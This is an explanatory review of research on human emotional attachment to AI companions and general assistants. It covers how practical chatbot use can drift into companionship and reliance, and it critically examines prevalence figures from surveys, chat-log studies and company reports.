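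Another respondent deliberately told Replika nothing personal and talked to it only about science, yet still called it a friend. This is hard to explain if closeness grows through disclosure. It also gives little support to attachment theory, because there is no sign that the respondent went to the chatbot for comfort. A third respondent had built up two Replikas to high levels in the app but felt no attachment to either, since they were "merely programs". Spending a lot of time with a chatbot is therefore not enough by itself to create attachment.

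*My AI Friend* lists 19 participants, five of whom had ended their friendship with Replika by the time of the interview. Four of those five had a human partner, compared with five of the 14 who were still friends with it. Attachment theory would predict a difference in this direction, but this is only a rough test. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight, and a partner is not necessarily someone to confide in.

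The theories may describe different parts of the same process. Distress could explain why some people start confiding in a chatbot and why its reply means so much to them, and disclosure could explain how the relationship deepens from one conversation to the next. To check this, researchers would need to record people's moods and what they confide from the first day, then see which better predicts how close they feel to the chatbot a week later.

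### Why some people stay through the faults

More recent interviews have mostly supported the idea of stages. Dogruel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 Replika users and found that their relationships with the chatbot developed similarly to human ones, with self-disclosure again deepening intimacy. But technical limitations didn't bother these users much. They noticed that Replika forgot things, and the relationship progressed anyway.

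This seems to contradict the 12-week study, where technical difficulties ended some relationships. Improvements to the chatbot in the meantime may partly explain the difference. Timing could matter too, because a new user has little reason to put up with a baffling reply in the second week, while someone who has confided in Replika for a year has more to lose by leaving. People who left because of its poor memory would also be less likely to volunteer for an interview about their bond with it.

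Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick studied this kind of commitment in *Love, Marriage, Pregnancy* (2025). They collected written answers from 29 people aged 16 to 72 who had chosen Replika's romantic setting. They used the *investment model*, a theory that a couple's commitment depends on how satisfied the partners are, how much they have put into the relationship, and how good their alternatives look.

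The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* quotes the answers at length, and they contain all three. Most participants described an emotional connection, and some called their Replika a husband or wife. They had also put a lot of work into the relationship. One woman spent six weeks training her Replika to treat her the way she liked, and another edited photographs to show the two of them together. Several role-played marriages or pregnancies. Many thought human partners compared badly with their Replika, often because of painful past relationships.

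Investment helps explain why someone might stay even when the chatbot becomes less rewarding. A 28-year-old woman said it wouldn't be real love if she left "because of some hiccups". Some participants stayed committed even after the company removed erotic roleplay, which upset almost all of them.

Isolation also doesn't fully explain why people in the study turned to chatbots. A number of them were married or had a partner, but felt that a particular need wasn't being met. One man wrote that he could love his Replika with an intensity his wife couldn't handle. People like him have someone to turn to, but not for everything. Attachment theory can explain this if "nobody available" means nobody available for that need, but then it no longer predicts that chatbot attachment will be concentrated among isolated people.

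The 29 participants came from Replika groups on Facebook and Reddit, so they are hardly typical users, and 20 were men, according to Sex and Psychology, a blog that also covered the study.

### Dependence after disclosure

Interviewees can only describe what they remember, so records of actual conversations are valuable. But chatbot conversations are usually private, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have resorted to studying court documents and simulated users, according to Lindahl (2026) in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*.

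Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that consisted only of storytelling. Three to five people read each history and labelled messages that showed any of 14 behaviours related to overreliance. They separately labelled signs of harm that seemed to come from the relationship with the chatbot.

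At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. The most common was sharing one's private life, which appeared in 35 histories. People who started doing this tended to continue, averaging about 17 such messages per history. This is roughly consistent with social penetration theory.

Telling a chatbot about one's private life may not belong on a list of warning signs, because people form most close relationships this way, including good ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no single behaviour shows dependence or harm, and they found signs of harm in only 12 histories.

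In those 12, users sometimes expressed dependence after they had disclosed a problem and received support. One woman told her chatbot how painful it would be to lose her boyfriend, and it advised her on how to keep the relationship or step back from it. She then said she felt sad to be talking to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. Another user, who had found the conversations comforting, said they hadn't realised how lonely they were until they started talking.

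In these cases, disclosure, support and dependence occur close together, but that doesn't show that one caused the next. The woman attributed her dependence to having nobody else to talk to, the condition that Xie and Pentina emphasise. She might have felt dependent on anyone who listened. The chatbot's support may also have made her less inclined to look for somebody else, but we can't tell from the conversation.

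Dependency may have more to do with relying on the chatbot's judgement than with confiding in it. Expressions of dependency coincided with trusting the chatbot's personal advice 11 times and with sharing one's private life seven times, even though users shared private matters about three times as often as they showed that kind of trust. This is only a hint, because all the labelled cases of dependency came from six people's conversations.

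Most of the histories were also too short to show a relationship developing. Half of the donors whose messages had usable dates had histories covering only two or three hours. A few histories covered many months, and only those could show whether reliance follows disclosure or is there from the beginning.

### A friend that risks nothing and needs nothing

Theories of friendship assume that each person can hurt or disappoint the other. When a man tells a colleague about his failing marriage, the colleague could repeat the story. If the colleague then mentions his own divorce, both have something private at risk. Replika can also produce a confession, but it has no reputation to lose and no past to be ashamed of. Skjuve concludes in a thesis that social penetration theory must accept this lack of mutual disclosure to apply to chatbots. Dogruel and colleagues likewise found that users benefited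 emotionally without expecting an equal exchange.

People can confide in Replika faster because they don't have to listen to anyone else's troubles first, or wonder whether they have said too much too soon. But a friend who reveals a secret takes a risk, which is evidence of trust. Replika risks nothing when it does the same, so the user learns little about whether, or how much, it values the relationship.

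Replika also has no tangible needs for its users to attend to. Smith and colleagues point out that people benefit from supporting their partners and making sacrifices for them, and that a chatbot without such needs offers little opportunity for this. Several people in *My AI Friend* noticed how much power this lack of needs gave them, and some disliked it.

Many users still behave as though Replika has needs. Xie and Pentina's respondents comforted it when it apologised for a mistake and tried to cheer it up when it seemed sad, although they knew it was a program. Most of the 19 people whom Brandtzaeg and colleagues interviewed felt that they were, in a sense, Replika's whole world. Some felt responsible for it because it had nobody else. A few felt so guilty that their side of the friendship seemed less voluntary. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues read, one woman told her chatbot that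 she felt guilty for not spending more time with it.

This guilt may keep people in the relationship, because leaving feels like abandoning someone. Under social penetration theory, it should drive them away, since it is a drawback of the relationship. People feel less of this pressure with a human friend who has other friends.

Attachment theory fits a one-sided bond better, since a baby doesn't have to look after its mother. But adults in close relationships usually both give and receive care, and a carer is supposed to deal with danger as well as offer comfort. One of Xie and Pentina's respondents turned to Replika when she was ill and had no family nearby to take care of her, and although it could keep her company, she still had to get her own medicine.

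## How does practical use of a general assistant turn into companionship?

People who install Replika know that it offers them a friend, but some people who open ChatGPT for help with a task also end up talking to it for company. In their accounts, the change often begins with a task that involves their feelings. The chatbot does the task and adds some sympathy, the person says a little more, and one day they come back without a task. This certainly happens, but it is much less clear how often, because most of the evidence comes from people who have experienced it.

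### From a tense email to a chat without a task

Suppose Ana, a project manager, gets a rude message from a colleague and asks ChatGPT for a firm but polite reply. To get a good draft, she has to explain the quarrel, and her feelings come out in the explanation whether or not she means them to, which wouldn't happen if she asked for a spreadsheet formula.

ChatGPT writes the draft and adds a line about how frustrating the situation must be. Ana didn't ask for comfort, but the model's training makes a sympathetic reply likely.

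Ana answers the sympathetic line instead of copying the email and closing the window. She types that the colleague has been like this since March and that she has started to dread Mondays. Neither detail improves the email, and the assistant's next reply is about the dread.

A week later she has another bad day and no email to write, and she opens ChatGPT anyway. Her practical use has become companionship, and if she keeps doing this it will become emotional reliance. She could have reached this point without planning to, but this time she probably knows she has come for company.

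Something similar happened to a 34-year-old man who began asking ChatGPT for medical advice after his son's diagnosis with a chronic condition. In time he also came to treat it as someone he could confide in. He was one of 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika whom Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, interviewed. (The team first released the study as *She's Like a Person but Better*.)

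Companionship can also grow out of a task that isn't upsetting. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) spoke to someone who had created a chatbot character to help them learn a new job in healthcare. The user talked to it every day, the conversation strayed from work, and "at one point," they said, "I started calling her a friend". Giving the chatbot a character from the start probably made it easier to befriend than a bare assistant.

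Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a gradual case for BBC Science Focus. Vera (not her real name), a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food and to write a little poem. In November 2025, she and Teddy, her customised version of Claude, declared their love. She says she hadn't been looking for an AI companion and "it just kind of happened".

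Vera's husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. She says her alternatives are talking to herself or to the dogs. She started using AI because of the dog food, but her isolation is probably a better explanation for why she kept talking to it. Tait also questioned Teddy, and its answers described how much Vera's self-esteem had improved. A model playing her devoted partner generated those answers, so they aren't independent evidence about her.

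### A change that people may not notice

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 adults in the United States over six months. They interviewed all of them at the start, and eight kept a diary for four weeks. All 18 used a general-purpose assistant for emotional support, but most had first used it for coursework, planning or looking things up. Later they also asked it for relationship advice, vented to it, or used it to try to diagnose themselves.

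The team calls this *relational drift*, Wei's (2026) term for a chatbot's gradual move into roles such as confidante or near-therapist.

Participants often revealed diagnoses, traumas, money troubles and conflicts with partners while they were supposedly using the chatbot for something else. This is good evidence for the first step in Ana's story, in which private matters come up in practical chats. Some of the diary-keepers also kept the chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked, so complaining to it would take little thought.

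According to Vecchione and colleagues, the shift from practical use to companionship was so gradual that many people didn't notice it. One participant couldn't remember how it had started, and realised it had happened only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Even after noticing, people rarely stopped.

However, people can forget a change that they noticed perfectly well at the time. The diaries can't settle this, because by the time they began everyone was already using a chatbot for emotional support at least once a week. (The team had made that a condition of taking part.)

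Because of the same condition, "most arrived through tasks" can only mean that most of these emotional users had been practical users first. It doesn't show that practical users usually become emotional ones. Most people with a general-purpose assistant have probably used it for a task at some point, so practical beginnings would be common in such a group even if the tasks had nothing to do with the later emotional use.

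### How often do these relationships begin on purpose?

*My Boyfriend is AI* provides the main figures on relationships with AI that began by accident. The researchers collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on a Reddit forum about AI partners, which had more than 27,000 members at the time. They then used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each post in 19 ways, including how the relationship had started.

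The paper's overview says AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally". It reports that 10.2% of the posts describe a relationship that developed unintentionally through productivity-focused use, while 6.5% describe one the writer had deliberately sought.

The 10.2% covers every kind of unintended beginning, and only 6.6% began with practical use. Most of the remaining 3.6% began with entertainment or curiosity. So the forum had about as many posts about relationships that grew out of a task (roughly 99) as about relationships that people had sought (roughly 98).

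The other 83.3% of posts don't say how the relationship began, and someone sharing an anniversary picture has no particular reason to mention it. Among the 250 or so posts that do give an origin, about 61% describe an accident and 39% a deliberate choice, so deliberate beginnings are a minority in this group but not rare. "Rarely" would be the right word for deliberate beginnings overall only if almost all of the other relationships had also started by accident, and nobody knows whether they did.

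Even that split is uncertain. To check the labels, the team gave the same posts to a second model, GPT-5-nano. When the models had to choose a single category, their answers had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. When they could choose several labels, they agreed on about half of the labels that either one chose.

This agreement is moderate and averaged over many kinds of label, so the models may have agreed more or less than this about how relationships began. Rank correlation also makes little sense for categories with no natural order, since "began with work" doesn't rank above or below "began with grief". Two models can agree and both be wrong, so a sample labelled by human readers would be a better check. If Claude mislabelled just 28 deliberate beginnings as accidental, the true numbers are equal.

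The choice of posts may matter more than the labelling. Reddit's system gave the team only the top-ranked posts, so members' votes partly determined the sample. A post about a poetry project that turned into love probably attracts more votes than one from a lonely person who went looking for a chatbot. People who tried an AI partner and gave up are mostly missing from the sample.

Members also have a reason to say that the relationship began unintentionally. In posts introducing their partners, they repeatedly stress that they never went looking for one. One wrote that the relationship with "Mac" developed over months of creative projects and problem-solving. Others add that they have families, friends and good jobs. The researchers interpret such stories as members presenting themselves as rational people who happened to discover love. The stories may be true, but people who want to tell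 them have to say how the relationship began, while people who were simply lonely can leave that out.

More than a third of the posts (36.7%) name ChatGPT, and only 1.6% name Replika. The team suggests that people may value ChatGPT's conversational ability over features designed for romance, but notes that Replika users have their own forums. The mix of products also affects the count of accidental relationships. People are less likely to find companionship by accident on an app that advertises it, so a forum full of ChatGPT users should contain more accidental relationships than one full of Replika users.

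In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, mostly on general-purpose assistants. Three said their relationship grew out of practical tasks such as job applications, and four said theirs grew out of creative work such as writing or role-play. None reported setting out to have a romance with an AI.

This is more one-sided than the Reddit result, but not fully independent of it. The interviewees came from AI companion communities, including the same forum, and from TikTok accounts about AI companionship, so they may have picked up the same way of telling the story. Someone who didn't intend a romance may still have wanted company.

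In four of the 13 cases, the user remembered the chatbot making the first romantic move. It suddenly called the user "wife" or "husband", or itself the user's "boyfriend", and the user considered that the start of the relationship. A romance can therefore begin without the person deciding to start one. The user probably still contributed to it, because the model is more likely to produce the word "wife" after weeks of affectionate messages. One interviewee thought their companion flirted because it was mirroring them.

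Some beginnings are neither clearly accidental nor clearly deliberate. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees first tried AI after seeing an advertisement for AI companionship, but started by asking for things like a cookie recipe. This "snowballed" until they were using Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT as "extensions of their emotional workload". A classifier given only the recipe request would count this case as practical use, but might count it as deliberate if given the advertisement.

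### Does a good experience change whom people turn to next?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people commonly come across emotional support from AI while doing something else, and that a good experience changes where they look for support afterwards. They call this second effect *path dependence*, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

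For example, Ana wants to ring her sister after a horrible day, but it is midnight and her sister is asleep. She tells ChatGPT about it instead, and the answer is better than she expected. The next time she is upset, her sister is awake, but Ana opens ChatGPT again because she now believes it is good at this and knows it won't be tired or busy. If her sister had been awake the first time, Ana might never have found out how well ChatGPT could respond.

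Shi and colleagues expect path dependence to be stronger with AI than with a human confidant. An assistant is available at any hour and responds in much the same way each time, whereas a friend may be wonderful one day and distracted another. Going back to people therefore starts to look like more effort.

The evidence that people move from practical use to companionship unintentionally is weak. Shi and colleagues give hypothetical examples of a worker who vents while drafting a tense email, someone who reveals guilt while composing an apology, and a patient who reveals anxiety while preparing questions for a doctor. Their main evidence is the Reddit study, which has the problems described above. They also cite a US survey in which about a quarter of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. This shows that such use is common, but those people could have sought support on purpose.

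Shi and colleagues rest the remainder of their case on an analogy with friendship at work, in which two people collaborate, one shares something personal, the other responds warmly, and the relationship changes. They cite no research on workplace friendships, so the analogy can only make their account plausible. It may understate how easily the change happens, because a colleague might be cold or repeat what they hear, while an assistant is nearly always warm. But Ana sees her colleagues every day whether she wants to or not, and one who likes her may come and find her at lunch, whereas she usually has to open ChatGPT herself.

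A 28-day randomised trial of daily five-minute chats with ChatGPT provides better evidence for path dependence. Among participants who had to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those who had to stick to non-personal topics.

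That last group is the closest to purely practical users, and their preferences hardly changed. This suggests that personal conversation shifts people's preferences, and that merely getting used to the chatbot doesn't. The trial therefore supports the later part of Ana's story, from confiding to wanting to confide again. It can't show how she got from the email to confiding, and it doesn't refute the idea that people stumble into emotional support, because the rules kept this group away from personal subjects they might otherwise have strayed into.

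It also doesn't show that Ana's later choices would change. Participants reported their preferences, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not match what people do. They cite Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, who found that people choose to receive human empathy even though they rate AI's empathy higher. So Ana could be impressed by ChatGPT and still ring her sister. Path dependence also implies that going back becomes harder. To test that, researchers would have to see whom the participants turned to in the months after the trial.

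### Heavy users who still treat ChatGPT as a tool

If practical use regularly turned into companionship, we should see it among heavy ChatGPT users. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked 16 roles their chatbot might have for them, from 1 (least important) to 16 (most important). The table gives the average rank of five of these roles.

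| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

ChatGPT users ranked "partner" last of 16 roles and put "friend" in the lower half. They also reported much less love for their chatbot than Replika users did (2.4 against 6.6 on the same scale). The two groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally, but ChatGPT users were less willing to trust theirs emotionally, for example by admitting their worst mistakes to it.

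"Advisor" was near the top for both groups, and practical use may most easily become personal when people ask for advice. Someone who asks whether to leave their husband may want an answer, just as they would if they asked whether to sign a contract, but they also have to describe the marriage.

This is the best evidence here that heavy practical use usually stays practical. But the survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether "friend" had been moving up the rankings, and some participants had used ChatGPT for only a few weeks or months.

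In the interviews, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third had also found some emotional support in it. This was most noticeable among people going through a major life change. One young man, for instance, had moved to a new city, felt isolated, and started using ChatGPT "like a counselor".

Many others had considered that kind of use and decided against it. Some objected that an AI can't return anyone's feelings, and some worried about "losing control" and becoming dependent. They had noticed the possibility before it happened to them, unlike the participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study who noticed only after getting upset.

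Friendly habits do not reliably predict companionship with a chatbot, though they can look like the first step in hindsight. One member of the Reddit forum opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding emoji and saying please and thank you, moved on to terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. Most of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed were also polite to their chatbots during tasks, but most of the ChatGPT users among them still saw it mainly as a tool.

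### Users who moved the other way

About half of the 15 Replika users interviewed also gave their companion practical jobs, such as helping with their writing or language skills. One woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and the mentor advised her on her relationship with the friend.

The same conversation can provide both practical help and companionship. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees starts the day by talking through what needs doing in a voice chat while getting ready. The chatbot keeps track of this person's calendar and asks about their day. Eom and Renner argue that people come to experience technical features such as memory and availability as qualities of somebody they know. A calendar reminder from a chatbot can then feel like attention from a friend.

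For other people in the same study, the emotional side of using a chatbot faded. One had used a dedicated therapy chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it on realising "I can do it on my own". Another no longer needed to give the chatbot a persona to work through their feelings. A third had been in an intense, partly sexual relationship with a companion, but their interactions became much less sexual and less frequent after the person married someone else. This person still felt bonded to the companion and liked to check on it, comparing it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer".

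These cases count against a strong version of path dependence, in which each good experience makes the next visit more likely. The person who deleted the therapy chatbot left because it had helped. Moving away is probably more common than these interviews suggest, because all 20 interviewees came from Reddit forums about AI companions, where people who have lost interest are unlikely to see a recruitment post. Another interviewee called Claude "a coping tool, and that's about it" and planned to stop once a stressful period had passed, but was still using it when interviewed.

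## How many casual users become reliant, and how many stop?

Probably only a small minority of the people who try a chatbot come to rely on it emotionally, but nobody has a good estimate of how small. To get one, researchers would have to follow a large, ordinary group of new users and count how many became reliant. Instead, interviewers have mostly found people who were already attached to a chatbot and asked how it started.

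Interviewing only attached users can give a misleading picture of how often curiosity leads to attachment. Suppose that 10,000 people install a companion app, of whom 9,000 are curious and 1,000 are lonely (all these numbers are invented). A year later, 3% of the curious people (270) and 9% of the lonely people (90) are attached to the chatbot. A researcher who interviews the attached users will find that 75% of them started out curious, and might conclude that curiosity often leads to attachment. But 97% of the curious people did not become attached, and the lonely people were three times as likely to become attached as the curious ones.

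If attachment were five times as common, affecting 15% of the curious people and 45% of the lonely ones, the researcher would still find that 75% of attached users started out curious. Interviewing more attached users wouldn't show which rate is right, because the share would be the same in either case. To find the rate, the researcher would also have to count the people who tried the app and never got attached (9,640 of them in the first version), and they are unlikely to volunteer for a study of people who love their chatbot.

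### How many people use AI for company?

A survey of the general population avoids this problem because it includes people who never took to chatbots. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked its 2,028 participants, a sample built to match the UK census, about their use of AI over the past year. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so about one in eight of those who had used AI this way did so every day.

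That ratio doesn't show how many occasional users become daily users, because some of the daily users may have wanted company from the beginning and some of the occasional ones may have started only the week before. Daily use is also not the same as dependence. The participants had agreed to spend a month talking to an AI, so the sample probably included few people who strongly dislike chatbots, however closely its ages and regions matched the census. The true figures for the UK may therefore be somewhat lower.

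Companies can look at what people type instead of asking them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer pointed out that this came to about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI looked for something narrower than ordinary attachment. Its example of a worrying pattern is an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to problematic use. Someone who says goodnight to ChatGPT every evening but otherwise has a full life might not count. A badly dependent person who wrote nothing revealing that week would not count either.

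Small errors can also change the estimate a lot because the cases it counts are so rare. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. In a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If the system wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary users, about 1,000 of those 1,500 are mistakes, and the true share is a third of the published one. If the system misses most of the real cases, the true share is higher than published. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and outsiders can't check them because they have no access to the conversations.

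### Why shares of users and shares of messages differ

OpenAI found the same signs of attachment in only 0.03% of messages, a fifth of the share of users who showed them. This is expected because even people devoted to ChatGPT also ask it about things like recipes and tax. If the flagged users write as many messages as everybody else, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they write four times as many, about one in twenty does. Counting messages therefore tends to make emotional use look rarer than counting users does, unless emotional users write far more than everybody else.

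Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, which classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which the user had some emotional or psychological need. Most of these involved coaching or advice about other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations analyzed.

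The share is low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, which gives people who want it a good reason to go elsewhere. The analysis also left out requests to write stories and any roleplay in which the user sent fewer than four messages.

The 2.9% is a share of conversations and can't be turned into a share of users. Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations with Claude, and 290 of those conversations are emotional. Three people who talk about almost nothing else could account for all 290, or nearly everybody could have had about three. In the first case a few people would be at risk of reliance, and in the second there might be none. Anthropic didn't analyse individual users, so its figures can't distinguish between the two cases. It did notice that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although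 the person hadn't come for that. This is some evidence that people drift from practical use to companionship in ordinary chats, but Anthropic didn't give a rate.

A newer figure is higher but isn't comparable. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a million randomly chosen conversations came from people who wanted guidance about their own lives, such as whether to take a job. More than half of these conversations concerned health or careers and only 12% concerned relationships, according to the University of Michigan. Relationship advice therefore made up under 1% of all conversations, and asking for advice once does not amount to reliance.

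| Counted among | What they did or showed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults | Used AI for company or emotional support in the past year | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |
| UK adults | Did so every day | 4% | Kirk and colleagues |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT messages | Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% | OpenAI |
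| Claude conversations, 2025 | Emotional or psychological need | 2.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations, 2025 | Companionship or roleplay | under 0.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations, 2026 | Personal guidance | about 6% | Anthropic |

The 4% and the 0.15% can both be correct, since most people who turn to AI for comfort every day probably never write anything that OpenAI's system would flag. But the figures are far enough apart that a writer could accurately quote the higher one to alarm readers or the lower one to reassure them.

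### A few heavy users account for much of the emotional use

A few people account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations with ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, covers more than three million conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers used a language model instead of human readers to answer a list of questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name.

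The team focused on "power users" of ChatGPT's voice mode, meaning anyone who was among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mainly English to it. Most of these users showed most of the emotional signs on the list in less than 1% of their conversations. The most emotional tenth showed them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

If emotional use were a normal result of heavy use, it should have been common in this group. Besides talking to ChatGPT a great deal, they did so aloud, and in an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations most of the signs had been 3 to 10 times as frequent in voice chats as in typed ones. Yet most of them hardly ever got emotional with it. When the team surveyed 4,076 voice users, the power users were only slightly more likely than a random sample to consider ChatGPT a friend, and in both groups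 this was a minority view. (The data come from late 2024, and people may use newer models differently.)

Phang and colleagues also checked whether people became more emotional with ChatGPT over time. For each power user who had been active on at least 14 days, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing each emotional sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small number of people showed a rise.

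This is the best evidence against the idea that ordinary heavy use slowly turns into emotional use for most people, but it isn't conclusive. The team followed people for three months at most, so it could easily have missed a change that takes a year. People joined the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and some may already have made the shift by then. For the few whose conversations did become more emotional, nobody knows whether the cause was ChatGPT's behaviour or something in their lives, such as a divorce.

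Alongside this work, the team ran a 28-day trial of daily five-minute chats with ChatGPT. Most of the 981 people who finished used it for little more than the required time, but a few again used it for far longer. The heaviest users ended the month with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use, and they socialised less. Participants chose how long to talk, though, so people who were already becoming dependent may have talked more.

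### Why the count depends on the question

Companionship is far more common on Character.AI, but the estimate depends heavily on what users are asked. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.8% of surveyed users named companionship as their main use, but 51% described their chatbots in terms of companionship. The paper was first released in 2025 as *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version.

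In the same survey, 46.8% of users who reported a main use other than companionship still described the chatbot in terms of companionship. Among those who reported using it mainly for entertainment, about 53% did.

Chat logs could in principle show what people actually do, and 237 participants donated theirs. Zhang and colleagues report that 92.9% of these donors had at least one conversation that counted as companionship, but that only 47.8% of people who hadn't named companionship as their main use had one. If both percentages refer to the donors, about 86% of the donors must have named companionship as their main use, but only about 12% of survey respondents did. One of the figures is probably wrong or describes a different group, so neither deserves much weight.

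Roleplay is an even bigger problem on this site. A user who writes a scene in which a pirate captain comforts a dying shipmate is having an emotional, intimate conversation but may not be seeking comfort. The researchers acknowledge that some of what they counted as companionship was part of a story.

None of these measures captures emotional reliance, because a person may call a character a friend but open the app only twice a month. Even regular users of AI companions mostly don't log on every day. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users, in which 15% logged on daily and 42% a few times a week.

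### What changes over a year

Researchers have to survey the same people twice to find out whether they drift towards using chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard from 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later.

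The standardised coefficients for these links were 0.32 for companionship and 0.28 for self-disclosure. If two people looked alike in the first survey, except that one was average in intensity of use and the other was one standard deviation higher (about where the top sixth of users begins), the more intensive user would typically score about a third of a standard deviation higher on companionship a year later. That difference is noticeable across a large group but doesn't predict well what any one person will do.

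Part of the link between how heavily people first used chatbots and their later scores comes from people who quit. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped, and the team scored them zero for companionship and self-disclosure. Light users were more likely to stop, so these zeros lowered light users' scores. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the coefficients fall to 0.28 and 0.19. When the team measured companionship by how those 331 described the relationship, rather than by how they rated their reasons for using the app, the coefficient was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance.

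"Intensity" is also a slightly misleading name for what the researchers measured. Their scale includes time spent per day, but also whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared and feel out of touch without them. People who agree with those statements are already somewhat attached. The result therefore shows that people who are strongly involved one year tend to be strongly involved the next, which is less striking than showing that heavy use produces attachment.

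Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated conversation can lead to social engagement even in people who didn't come for it. That may be true, but some of the people who seem to have moved towards companionship were probably already using the chatbot that way. The main analysis accounted for earlier companionship use with a question that allowed only one main use, and nearly half the people who chose something other than companionship were already describing the chatbot as some kind of companion. When the team used people's descriptions in both surveys instead, the coefficient for early intensity was 0.20 in the full group, down from 0.32.

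People's descriptions of their chatbots changed little over a year. "Supportive companion" went from 40.2% to 42.3% of the descriptions, "tool, assistant and system" from 43.8% to 40.5%, and romantic or intimate partners from 3.3% to 3.6%.

This seems hard to reconcile with the increase, mentioned earlier, from 173 to 217 people who described some form of companionship. One explanation is that people added descriptions without dropping the old ones. The number whose answers covered several kinds of use rose from 153 to 180, so a user who wrote "tool" the first time may have written "tool, friend" the second. The increase is also a net figure, so it could mean that 44 people gained a companion and nobody lost one, or that 80 gained one and 36 lost one. The second case would suggest that these relationships are much less stable.

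The follow-up found only weak evidence that confiding in a chatbot brings people closer to it. In the full group, people who confided more at the start were not clearly more likely to use the chatbots intensively, or for companionship, a year later. Among those who kept using chatbots, early confiding predicted using them for companionship on one of the two measures. A year may be too long a gap to detect a process that people say takes days or weeks.

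### How many people stop?

The 108 people who had stopped using chatbots were a quarter of those who answered the second survey. People who had used chatbots more intensively were more likely to continue, with the odds roughly doubling for each additional standard deviation in intensity. People who had named companionship as their main use were no more likely to continue than anyone else, which suggests that companionship itself is not what makes chatbots hard to leave.

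The paper isn't entirely clear about what these people had stopped using. It describes them in one place as no longer using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. Someone who had moved a long-running friendship from Character.AI to ChatGPT would fit only the first description. Two surveys a year apart also can't show whether someone has left for good or will reinstall the app later, perhaps after a breakup.

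The larger worry is the 743 people who never answered the second survey. Most of them couldn't be contacted, because about 60% of the original group, or roughly 700 people, were no longer active on Prolific, the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. About nine in ten of the people the team could still reach replied. It is somewhat reassuring that leaving a site for paid surveys has no obvious connection with leaving a chatbot.

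Still, the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't, had lower wellbeing, and were more likely to be single. Since intensive users are the most likely to continue, having fewer of them return probably makes quitting look more common than it was. Without any assumptions about the missing people, the share of the original group who stopped could be anywhere from 9%, if all of them carried on using chatbots, to 72%, if none did.

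The researchers adjusted for dropout using a *Heckman correction*, which estimates how likely each person was to return based on their first answers. This makes the links between early and later use more credible, but it can't fully account for unmeasured causes, such as a new baby that leaves someone with no time for surveys or chatbots.

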